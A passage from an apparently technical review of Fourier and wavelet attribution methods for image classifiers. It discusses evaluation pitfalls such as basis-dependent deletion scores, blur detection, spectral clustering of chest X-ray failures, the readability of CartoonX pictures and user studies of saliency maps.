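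Wavelet attributions have an advantage over Fourier ones here because they keep positions. Fine coefficients suggest an outline if they lie along an animal's edge, and texture if they are spread across its body. A profile that adds up the scores at each scale discards these positions. Kasmi and colleagues interpret a photograph of an elephant by scale, with fine texture in blue, contours at intermediate scales in red and coarse edges in yellow. But the sharp edge of an elephant's ear has large coefficients at all three scales, so the colours alone do not separate skin texture from outline.

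### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues measured texture reliance without using frequencies in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and recorded which class a network chose. Networks tended to follow the texture, while people tended to follow the shape. Lin and colleagues cite this difference as a starting point for their work on frequencies.

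This cue-conflict test would be a good way to evaluate spectral attributions. A pixel heatmap could cover the animal's whole body whether the network's output was "cat" or "elephant", so a method that distinguished the two cases would provide information the heatmap lacks. One could also measure how often each of many networks classifies by texture in this test, and check whether their wavelet or frequency scores on ordinary photographs predict that rate. Kasmi and colleagues say that their sparse wavelet masks recover the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues reported, but they support this with example pictures and do not compare the masks with cue-conflict results.

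A simple frequency profile may predict texture reliance poorly. In the gradient profiles of Krishnamachari and colleagues, training on artistically repainted images shifted sensitivity towards low frequencies, but adversarial training shifted it further. If low-frequency sensitivity meant little use of texture, adversarially trained networks would have to use texture even less than networks trained on repainted images, where texture is useless for classification. That is possible, and the cue-conflict test could check it.

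The test is also limited because it counts only the images for which the network gives one of the two expected answers, and because its composites don't look like photographs.

### Equal numbers of features, unequal parts of the image

Most of the numerical evidence that spectral attributions are better comes from removing or inserting features and measuring how the class score changes. Liu and colleagues compared their Fourier method, FFC, with pixel heatmaps by removing the same number of features for each. This comparison may not be fair, because a pixel and a Fourier coefficient can hold very different amounts of the image.

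In the signal (5, 3, 5, 3), the squared pixel values add up to 68. The largest pixel accounts for 25 of this, or 37 percent of the energy, while the largest Fourier coefficient, the constant wave, accounts for 64, or 94 percent. Removing one feature in four can therefore remove about a third of the energy if the features are pixels, or nearly all of it if they are Fourier coefficients. Yet the stripe detector, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, gets its whole score of 4 from the alternating wave, which has the remaining 6 percent of the energy.

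The same detector shows how this affects insertion and deletion scores. Its exact pixel attributions are (5, −3, 5, −3), and its exact wave attributions are 4 for the alternating wave and zero for the others. The table gives the detector's output as features are added to an empty signal (insertion) or removed from the full one (deletion), in order of attribution.

| Features added or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
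|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding pixels | 0 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Adding waves | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Removing pixels | 4 | −1 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Removing waves | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines and averaging gives an insertion score of 6 for pixels and 3.5 for waves. The deletion scores are −2 for pixels and 0.5 for waves, so insertion minus deletion is 8 for pixels and 3 for waves. Both attributions describe the detector perfectly, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of features.

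The test favours pixels in this example, but with photographs it usually favours waves and wavelets, because a few large coefficients contain most of the image's energy. On ImageNet, deleting the 10 percent of coefficients that FFC ranked highest reduced the network's confidence almost to zero. FFC tends to rank large coefficients highly, so this deletion probably removed most of the image's energy, whereas deleting 10 percent of the pixels leaves the other 90 percent unchanged.

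Kolek and colleagues found that random wavelet coefficients do no better than random pixels, but this does not settle whether wavelet attribution finds what pixel heatmaps miss. An image's squared coefficients add up to the same total in any orthonormal basis, so a random tenth of them holds a tenth of the energy on average.

In CartoonX, a 256-by-256 image has 65,536 coefficients per colour channel. After five rounds of the Haar transform, 64 of them describe the average brightness of large blocks. A random 1 percent of the coefficients contains, on average, fewer than one of these 64, while a ranking by size would put nearly all of them near the top for most photographs. A method could therefore beat the random control just by favouring large coefficients, so it should also have to beat the ranking by size.

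Even the margin over the size ranking is hard to compare between bases, because a strong control leaves less room for improvement. A better comparison would test every method on the same edited images. Researchers could blur the background, recolour the animal or smooth its fur, then measure how well each attribution predicts the change in the class score. Signed gradients in all orthonormal bases would tie on this test, because they predict the same change for the same edit. SmoothGrad and its wavelet version would therefore score equally, despite the large gap in the published results.

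### Stability scores have the same problem

Liu and colleagues also measured how much each explanation changes when they add noise to the image. On a vision transformer, FFC scored 0.085 and integrated gradients over pixels scored 0.908, where a lower score means less change. They conclude that frequency attributions resist noise better on large images.

FFC's stability may come partly from the coefficient sizes in its formula, since a little noise barely changes the largest coefficients of a photograph. The stability measure also seems to depend on units. For the same transformer, GradCAM's heatmap scored 61.3 after a Fourier transform and 0.254 after the inverse transform. The two versions differ only by a constant factor, so a measure of relative change should score them equally. Until someone corrects for this, the stability results are weak evidence about which basis is better.

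### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A picture that looks different from a pixel heatmap is the weakest evidence that a method has found something new, because any change of basis produces a different picture, even for a classifier that depends only on the brightness of one pixel. The woven fabrics, the harp and the elephant are useful illustrations of what the methods display, but readers cannot independently check whether the network used the displayed patterns.

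Agreement with known facts is more persuasive. Several methods indicate that adversarially trained networks depend less on fine detail than ordinary ones, and a new method that contradicted this would be suspect. But Kasmi and colleagues describe their version of the result as recovering what earlier filtering experiments had found, so it is more a confirmation of the method than a discovery about the networks. The pixel gradient also contains this difference, but the usual heatmap display hides it.

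Planted signals are better evidence because the experimenter knows the right answer, but the existing tests of spectral methods are rather easy. Kechris and colleagues built their classifier to sort by frequency, and Liu and colleagues tested FFC on planted signals without testing any pixel method on the same task.

The most convincing evidence would be an attribution that explains an error and leads to a repair that removes it. The solar panel detector comes closest, since blurring its training images helped it find far more panels, though it also produced many false alarms. But an engineer who compared the two image providers might have tried blurring without any wavelet scores.

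### Signals that pixel methods struggle with

Tests of pixel methods offer some evidence that heatmaps miss non-local signals. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained medical image classifiers on data with one of three planted clues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. It tested whether attributions reveal a network's reliance on the clue, both when the user knows what to look for and when the user has only images without the clue.

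Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, did best on clues the user already knew about. The attributions gave no useful warning of tags and stripes that the user did not know about. Blur was difficult on every measure, and no method reliably revealed that a network depended on it. The methods also often highlighted a planted clue in networks that did not use it. A spectral method would need to avoid these false alarms too, so finding high-frequency energy wherever an image contains it would not be enough.

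*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) uses five planted manipulations, including a blur applied outside a certain radius. Each manipulation has a known "effective region" that a good heatmap should highlight. This is a sensible test of which parts of an image a network uses. But even a heatmap that covers the blurred border perfectly does not show whether the network responds to the blur or to the objects there. Because the test scores only the highlighted region, a method gets no credit for identifying the blur.

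No known study compares pixel, Fourier and wavelet attributions on the same planted non-local signal. The closest experiments test only pixel methods, test only one spectral method, or change the image's frequencies directly without computing an attribution.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) is a good example of direct intervention. The "attribution" in its title means identifying which AI system generated an image. Filtering showed that its classifier kept its accuracy without low frequencies but lost it without high ones. The researchers then combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another, splitting them at 0.25 cycles per pixel. The image supplying the low frequencies could be a real photograph, the output of a different generator or a plain grey field.

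The transplant tests whether the high frequencies alone carry a generator's fingerprint. The effect weakened but persisted when the researchers scrambled the transplanted detail, which means that much of the fingerprint does not depend on where the detail sits in the image. A pixel heatmap is a poor tool for finding such a signal because the signal has no particular location. A frequency attribution might have suggested the same answer, but the researchers used only filters and transplants.

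### Would a spectral method detect blur?

Many spectral attribution methods would miss blur, even though it seems an ideal case for them because it is defined by missing high frequencies. Suppose a blur detector computes 4 − c², where c = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2 is the coefficient of the alternating wave. The sharp signal (5, 3, 5, 3) has c = 2 and scores 0, while the blurred signal (4, 4, 4, 4) has c = 0 and scores 4.

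At the blurred signal, c is zero, and so is the gradient in every basis. Integrated gradients from a black baseline has no difference in score to divide among the features, because a black image also lacks fine detail and scores 4. Removing the alternating wave changes nothing, because the signal does not contain it. All these methods return zeros, whether they use pixels, waves or wavelets.

The result changes if the baseline is the sharp signal (5, 3, 5, 3). Integrated gradients over pixels then give (1, 1, 1, 1), a flat map that shows only that every pixel mattered. Over waves, they assign the whole 4 to the alternating wave, the pattern whose absence the detector responded to. Over Haar coefficients, they assign 2 to each of the two fine ones, which also shows that the detail is missing on both sides. The spectral attributions reveal something that the pixel map doesn't, but only with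 a baseline that contains the missing detail, which a user who does not suspect blur has no obvious reason to choose.

CartoonX partly avoids this problem. If the classifier needs a blurred area, the mask has to keep that area's near-zero coefficients, but a user would have to inspect the mask values to notice that it kept them.

### A test that would settle more

Lin and colleagues have already built most of what a fair comparison needs. They made two versions of CIFAR-10 with added fine detail, which differs between classes in the first version and is the same for all classes in the second. They produced the detail with small trained filters, then put the original low frequencies back so that only the fine detail changed. The two datasets have similar amounts of energy at each frequency, but the added detail helps to identify the class only in the first.

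Each network was tested on its own version of the images. When only the frequencies beyond distance 10 were kept, the network trained on class-specific detail reached 79.0 percent accuracy and the one trained on shared detail reached 20.4 percent. An attribution method that mainly measures where an image has energy would give similar explanations for both networks, while one that measures what each network uses should give different ones.

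The experimenter would first confirm the difference by transplanting fine detail from images of one class into images of another and counting how often each network changes its prediction to the class the detail came from. The experimenter would then compute integrated gradients for both networks over pixels, Fourier coefficients and wavelet coefficients, using the same baselines throughout. People who don't know which network is which would look at the explanations and say which network relies on fine detail. Their rates of correct detections and false alarms could be compared across all three units, unlike insertion and deletion scores.

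The test needs more than one planted signal, because pixels, Fourier coefficients and wavelets each suit some signals better than others. In a 224-by-224 photograph, a 16-by-16 hospital tag covers 256 of 50,176 pixels but affects nearly all the Fourier coefficients. A wave across the whole frame affects nearly all the pixels but only two Fourier coefficients per colour channel. Wavelets suit a patch of stripes that appears in a different place each time. The test should include all three signals, background blur, and a strong wave shared by every class to catch methods that just pick the largest coefficient.

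### Finding failures without any attribution

An auditor may be able to learn when a classifier fails without scoring its features. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, group images by their frequency content and then check how well the classifier does on each group. They take the Fourier transform of every X-ray and average the coefficient magnitudes around each ring of equal frequency, which gives one curve per image from low to high frequencies. They then cluster images with similarly shaped curves, comparing the curves by correlation, which ignores overall brightness and contrast.

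They trained separate networks to detect three conditions: collapsed lung tissue, lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, and fluid around the lungs. All the training images came from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The test images came from CheXpert and three other collections, two American and one Spanish. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

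Performance varied more between the spectral groups than between random groups with the same sizes and proportions of sick patients, in some cases almost twice as much. This held with two to ten groups and for three kinds of network. It is good evidence that an X-ray's spectrum carries information about how well the classifier will do. The matched random groups also make this test better controlled than most of the attribution tests.

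The most striking result is for fluid around the lungs in the NIH collection, where the AUROC was 0.645 on the worst spectral group but between 0.824 and 0.863 on all groups based on age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. However, 0.645 is also the AUROC for the study's "outliers", a group that Halimi and colleagues made by merging all clusters with fewer than ten images. These images all have unusual spectra but may be unusual in different ways, so the group does not point to one cause. Halimi and colleagues also do not report a matched random control for the outlier groups, which matters because AUROC varies more by chance in a small group.

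Across three conditions and three outside collections, the outliers did worse than the full test set in seven of nine cases and better in two, with differences ranging from a fall of 0.209 to a rise of 0.043. In one case the fall was only 0.021, which does not fit the claim that outliers always stood clearly apart. On new CheXpert images, the outliers did not do markedly worse or better than other groups. Halimi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which already covered that collection's range of spectra.

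They compared their outliers with those found by two existing methods for detecting unfamiliar images. They averaged the absolute difference in AUROC, so a method could also score well by finding images that are easier than usual. Their case is stronger when the signs are kept, because the average change was −0.086 for the spectral outliers, compared with −0.025 and −0.032 for the other two methods.

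Grouping images by spectrum takes little computation and needs no access to the network's gradients. It covers a whole test set at once, while an attribution explains one image at a time. The clustering uses no diagnoses, but an auditor still needs them to tell which groups the network performs badly on, because an unusual spectrum sometimes went with better performance.

The groups are not evidence that the network relies on particular frequencies. An unusual spectrum might come from an old scanner, a portable machine used for very ill patients, or different software, and any of these could bring other changes that cause the errors. Halimi and colleagues found no obvious visual or demographic explanation, but there could still be one. A more direct test would be to give well-classified X-rays the average spectrum of a failing group, leave the phases unchanged, and run the classifier again.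 If the errors appeared, the spectrum would be at least part of the cause, and frequency attribution could help narrow down which band was responsible.

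## How readable the explanations are

Readers of frequency and wavelet attributions have to work out what the scores mean in the image, because the scores belong to waves and ripples while people are used to looking at objects. For example, a hospital that learns its classifier fails on X-rays with unusual spectra still has to find out what such a spectrum looks like in an X-ray. Researchers display these scores in four main ways: as a plot of the Fourier plane, as one bar per scale, as nested panels of wavelet coefficients, or as a picture rebuilt from the selected coefficients.

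### Four ways to display the scores

A plot of the Fourier plane has the same layout as a Fourier heat map, with one cell for each wave. A cell's direction from the centre is the direction in which brightness changes. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, horizontal stripes that repeat every 8 pixels complete 28 cycles from top to bottom, so they appear as a bright cell 28 steps above the centre and another 28 steps below it. The reader has to know that a bright cell above the centre means horizontal stripes, and that some plots put the lowest frequencies in a corner instead. The plot doesn't show where the stripes are in the photograph, so the reader can't tell whether they are on a sweater or on the blinds behind it.

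Bar charts of importance by scale are easier to read, because a reader needs to know only how large the details at each scale are. But these sizes can mislead. If software shrinks a photograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels across before classifying it, a detail 2 pixels wide at the finest scale was 8 pixels wide in the original. The names of the scales can also confuse readers. Kolek and colleagues call the finest scale the "lowest" in one place, then write that fine details require many "high-scale" coefficients, which is presumably a slip. Bar charts also don't show where the details are, or their shape or orientation.

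The nested panels show a score for every wavelet coefficient, omitting only the sign when the software plots absolute values. Five scales produce 16 panels, with three orientations at each scale and one small panel for the coarsest version of the image. The three largest panels, along the outer edge, hold the finest detail and fill three quarters of the display, regardless of how important that detail is to the classifier. A spot at column 200 and row 60 of a 256-by-256 image appears near column 100 and row 30 in each of these panels, and near column 6 and row 2 in the smallest. Readers must find the same object in all 16 panels and combine what they see.

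Kasmi and colleagues computed wavelet attributions for a photograph of a cat and a dog, once for each label. The cat's nose stood out more for "cat", but parts of the dog's face remained significant. They concede that the two animals are harder to separate in the attribution panels than in the photograph.

### Why a rebuilt picture is not a heatmap

The rebuilt picture takes the least training to look at because it resembles a simplified photograph, but this resemblance also makes it easy to misread. Each pixel's value is a brightness produced by all the kept coefficients that overlap there, rather than the pixel's importance, as it would be in a heatmap.

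Kolek and colleagues warn that CartoonX does not produce a heatmap. Suppose a bright wall contains the neighbouring pixel values (9, 7) and a dark coat contains (1, 0). If a mask removes the wall's fine Haar coefficient and keeps everything in the coat, the picture shows (8, 8) for the wall and (1, 0) for the coat. Someone who read it as a heatmap would think the wall mattered far more, although the mask kept fine detail only in the coat.

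CartoonX pictures are grey, so they cannot show whether colour helped the classifier. ShearletX keeps colour, but Kolek and colleagues note that it can distort colours the classifier does not need. A reader who doesn't know this could think the classifier detected a strangely coloured animal.

### A diaper, an Egyptian cat and a screw

The best-known CartoonX pictures explain three mistakes by MobileNetV3. The network classified the first photograph, of a man holding a dog, as "diaper". Kolek and colleagues see a man holding a baby in the CartoonX picture. They suggest that the network may have associated diapers with babies, and babies with the way the man is holding the dog.

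The second photograph shows a dog on a leopard-patterned chair, and the network labelled it "Egyptian cat". They interpret the picture as joining the dog's head to parts of the chair that form a cat's torso and legs. The third photograph shows the back of a man in a striped sweater. The network labelled it "screw" because, they say, it mistook the stripes for a screw.

They compare these pictures only with pixel-based explanations. The first three rows of the table are therefore predictions of what the other displays would show if the proposed readings were right. The last row gives the published interpretation.

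| Display | "Diaper" | "Egyptian cat" | "Screw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier plane | No clear mark for a pose | A diffuse patch for the irregular spots | Marks at the spacing and direction of the stripes |
| Bar per scale | Size of the important details | Size of the spots, mixed with other details of that size | Width of the stripes, mixed with other details of that size |
| Nested panels | Important edges, spread over many panels | Whether the details are on the chair or the dog | Stripes on the man's back |
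| Rebuilt picture | A man holding a baby | A cat made of dog and chair | A screw |

Only the rebuilt picture suggests an explanation in everyday terms for all three mistakes, but the viewer supplies part of it. Someone who already knows that the classifier answered "screw" will look for a screw, and a dog in a man's arms may resemble a baby to anyone once most of the detail is gone.

Image compression would be a useful control here too. People who don't know the network's answer could describe what they see in the CartoonX picture and in a version of the original image rebuilt from the same number of its largest coefficients. If they also see a baby in the compressed version, the resemblance comes from the simplification and is not evidence about the network. The same control would suit the ShearletX picture of the crab in the clothes hangers and another picture where, according to Kolek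 and colleagues, the method exposes an iron in a soccer ball.

### Editing the photographs

Even if everyone sees a baby, the network may have answered "diaper" for another reason. ImageNet has no class for babies, so the network's output cannot show directly whether it detected one. To test whether the pose caused the mistake, an experimenter could run the classifier on two edited versions of the image. The first would replace the dog with a bag of about the same size, held in the same way. The second would keep the dog but show it sitting on the floor beside the man. If the pose was the cause, the probability of "diaper" should stay high after the first edit and fall after the second.

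The chair also needs two edits, one that replaces the leopard pattern with plain fabric and one that moves the dog off the chair. If the spots alone caused the network to answer "Egyptian cat", that answer should disappear with the plain fabric but remain when the dog is moved. If the network combined the head and the chair into one animal, either edit should remove the answer. The second edit is more informative because it keeps both the dog and the patterned chair and changes only their arrangement.

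The experimenter could rotate the sweater's stripes by 90 degrees within the outline of the man's back. This would keep their width and contrast but make them run the wrong way for a screw's thread. If the probability of "screw" didn't change, the network would be responding to stripes in general or to something else in the photograph.

Each edit can leave seams or unnatural lighting, so one changed answer is weak evidence. It would help to make several versions of each edit, record the probability as well as the label, and make changes of similar size in parts of the photograph that the explanation marks as irrelevant. These edits change one object at a time, whereas the deletion test on the kite removed waves from the whole frame.

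### Pictures that nobody can read

Kolek and colleagues also show cases in which CartoonX fails. They say its explanations in these cases are uninterpretable and do not seem to explain the prediction. Most of the pixel methods they tried did not explain the same photographs particularly well either. They add that the cause of the failures is hard to establish, because a network may base a decision on something that makes no sense to people.

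The CartoonX paper usefully includes failed explanations, but it does not report how common they are. It reports that CartoonX consistently gave interpretable explanations on a random sample of photographs, but the researchers judged this themselves, without independent readers.

A test on the classifier could resolve part of the uncertainty about the cause. The experimenter would keep the selected coefficients, replace the others with fresh noise, and check the class probability. If it stays high, the selected coefficients are sufficient for the classification, but people cannot interpret them. If it falls, the optimisation has failed, perhaps because the penalty for keeping coefficients was too high.

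The same check should apply to attractive pictures. If only unreadable pictures count as failures, a picture that suggests a convincing but false explanation of the classifier's decision will count as a success.

### What the mother wavelet changes

The mother wavelet affects how both the panels and the rebuilt picture look. A CartoonX picture made with Haar wavelets consists of large squares, and a reader could mistake their borders for edges that the classifier needed.

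Kasmi and colleagues say the choice of wavelet depends on what the user wants to find. They recommend Haar wavelets for sharp edges, Daubechies wavelets for texture, and biorthogonal wavelets for curves, contours and symmetric structures.

Haar and Daubechies wavelets respond differently to smooth shading, such as that on a wall. If brightness rises evenly from pixel to pixel, as in (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), every fine Haar coefficient is −1/√2, because each compares two unequal neighbours. The Daubechies 3 wavelet used in CartoonX gives zero away from the borders, because its positive and negative parts cancel on any even slope. A Haar panel therefore shows faint detail all over the wall, while a Daubechies panel leaves it blank.

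A sharp edge looks thicker in the Daubechies 3 panel than in the Haar panel. At the finest scale, a step in brightness affects at most one Haar coefficient in each row of pixels but two or three Daubechies 3 coefficients, because the Daubechies 3 wavelet is six pixels long. The extra thickness does not mean that the classifier used a wider region.

A cautious reader would therefore compute the explanation with two wavelets and rely only on patterns that appear in both.

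### Do the explanations help people predict a classifier?

A good explanation should help its reader predict what the classifier will do with a new or altered image. No known user study has tested this for Fourier or wavelet explanations, so claims that they are easy to interpret rest on their designers' judgement. Studies of pixel heatmaps give some idea of how much these explanations might help.

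Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar images with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12 images, but not for the photograph itself. Participants who saw heatmaps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not.

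The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one extra photograph out of 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14, four of them wrongly. If those four counted as "recognised", as the scoring implies, someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71 percent, above either group's average.

Participants were worst at predicting errors. They were right for 46.9 percent of the false detections and 36.7 percent of the missed animals. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2 and 43.8 percent, which probably describe only the group with heatmaps.)

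The heatmaps also changed which features participants said they believed the network used. Features that a heatmap can highlight, such as body parts and outlines, made up 83.9 percent of those listed with heatmaps and 54.6 percent without. Participants paid less attention to general properties such as contrast and image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest adding measures of such properties to heatmaps. A bar for each scale could provide some of these measures, but its effect on predictions would need testing.

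The closest study that involves frequencies is *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* by Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021). They trained one vision transformer to tell real faces from computer-generated ones, and another on the same images after a filter had smoothed away fine detail. The first model was right on 99.97 percent of test images and the second on 98.57 percent. On filtered images, the first model's accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, so it apparently depended on the fine detail.

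Eighty-four participants compared heatmaps from the two networks and chose the one closer to their own idea of why a face was fake. Heatmaps from the network trained without fine detail received 71 percent of the votes. The votes measure only agreement with the participants' reasons, and an accurate explanation of the other network should differ from those reasons because that network used detail people can hardly see. Most participants also felt they had become better at spotting fakes, but the study did not test this.

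A broader review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), covers 68 user studies of heatmaps. Studies found no effect more often than a benefit, and some found that heatmaps made people perform worse. Heatmaps also led people to accept wrong predictions. Rebuilt pictures could make this worse, since a picture of a baby makes the wrong prediction "diaper" seem almost reasonable.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a task that would suit spectral explanations. Participants saw an image with its class, then chose which of two partly covered versions the network was more likely to put in the same class. A spectral version of the task could replace the covered images with the man in a plain sweater and the same man with the stripes rotated. Separate groups would see a pixel heatmap, one of the four spectral displays, or no explanation. The edits should also include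 changes of colour and position, so that the task does not favour participants shown wavelets.

### Which display suits which user

Bar charts are best for an engineer who wants to compare several networks. They do not show location, but this matters little in an average over many photographs, and differences between networks are easy to see. The comparison requires the same photographs, image size and wavelet for every network. *Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method*, the web page for WAM, states that the assessment needs only a forward pass through the network, but computing gradients takes backward passes too. If the engineer suspects a regular artefact, such as a grid left by image compression, a plot of the Fourier plane is more useful because it separates spacings and directions that a bar combines.

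An auditor of a single decision needs to see location and shape. The rebuilt picture is useful for forming hypotheses, and the panels can show the scale and location of the detail that supports the decision. Neither is enough as proof in the auditor's report without an edited image and the classifier's output for it.

Translating scales into physical sizes, as in the work on rooftop solar panels, helps domain experts most, because they then don't need to know what a wavelet is. Kasmi and colleagues chose the Haar wavelet for that task because they were interested in objects with sharp edges. They suggest that in medical scans, coarse scales may correspond to the outlines of organs or lesions and fine scales to the texture of diseased tissue, but they report no test with doctors. A radiologist would probably need the scores drawn over the scan, with each scale labelled in millimetres, and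 would still have to check whether an outline appeared at the fine scales.
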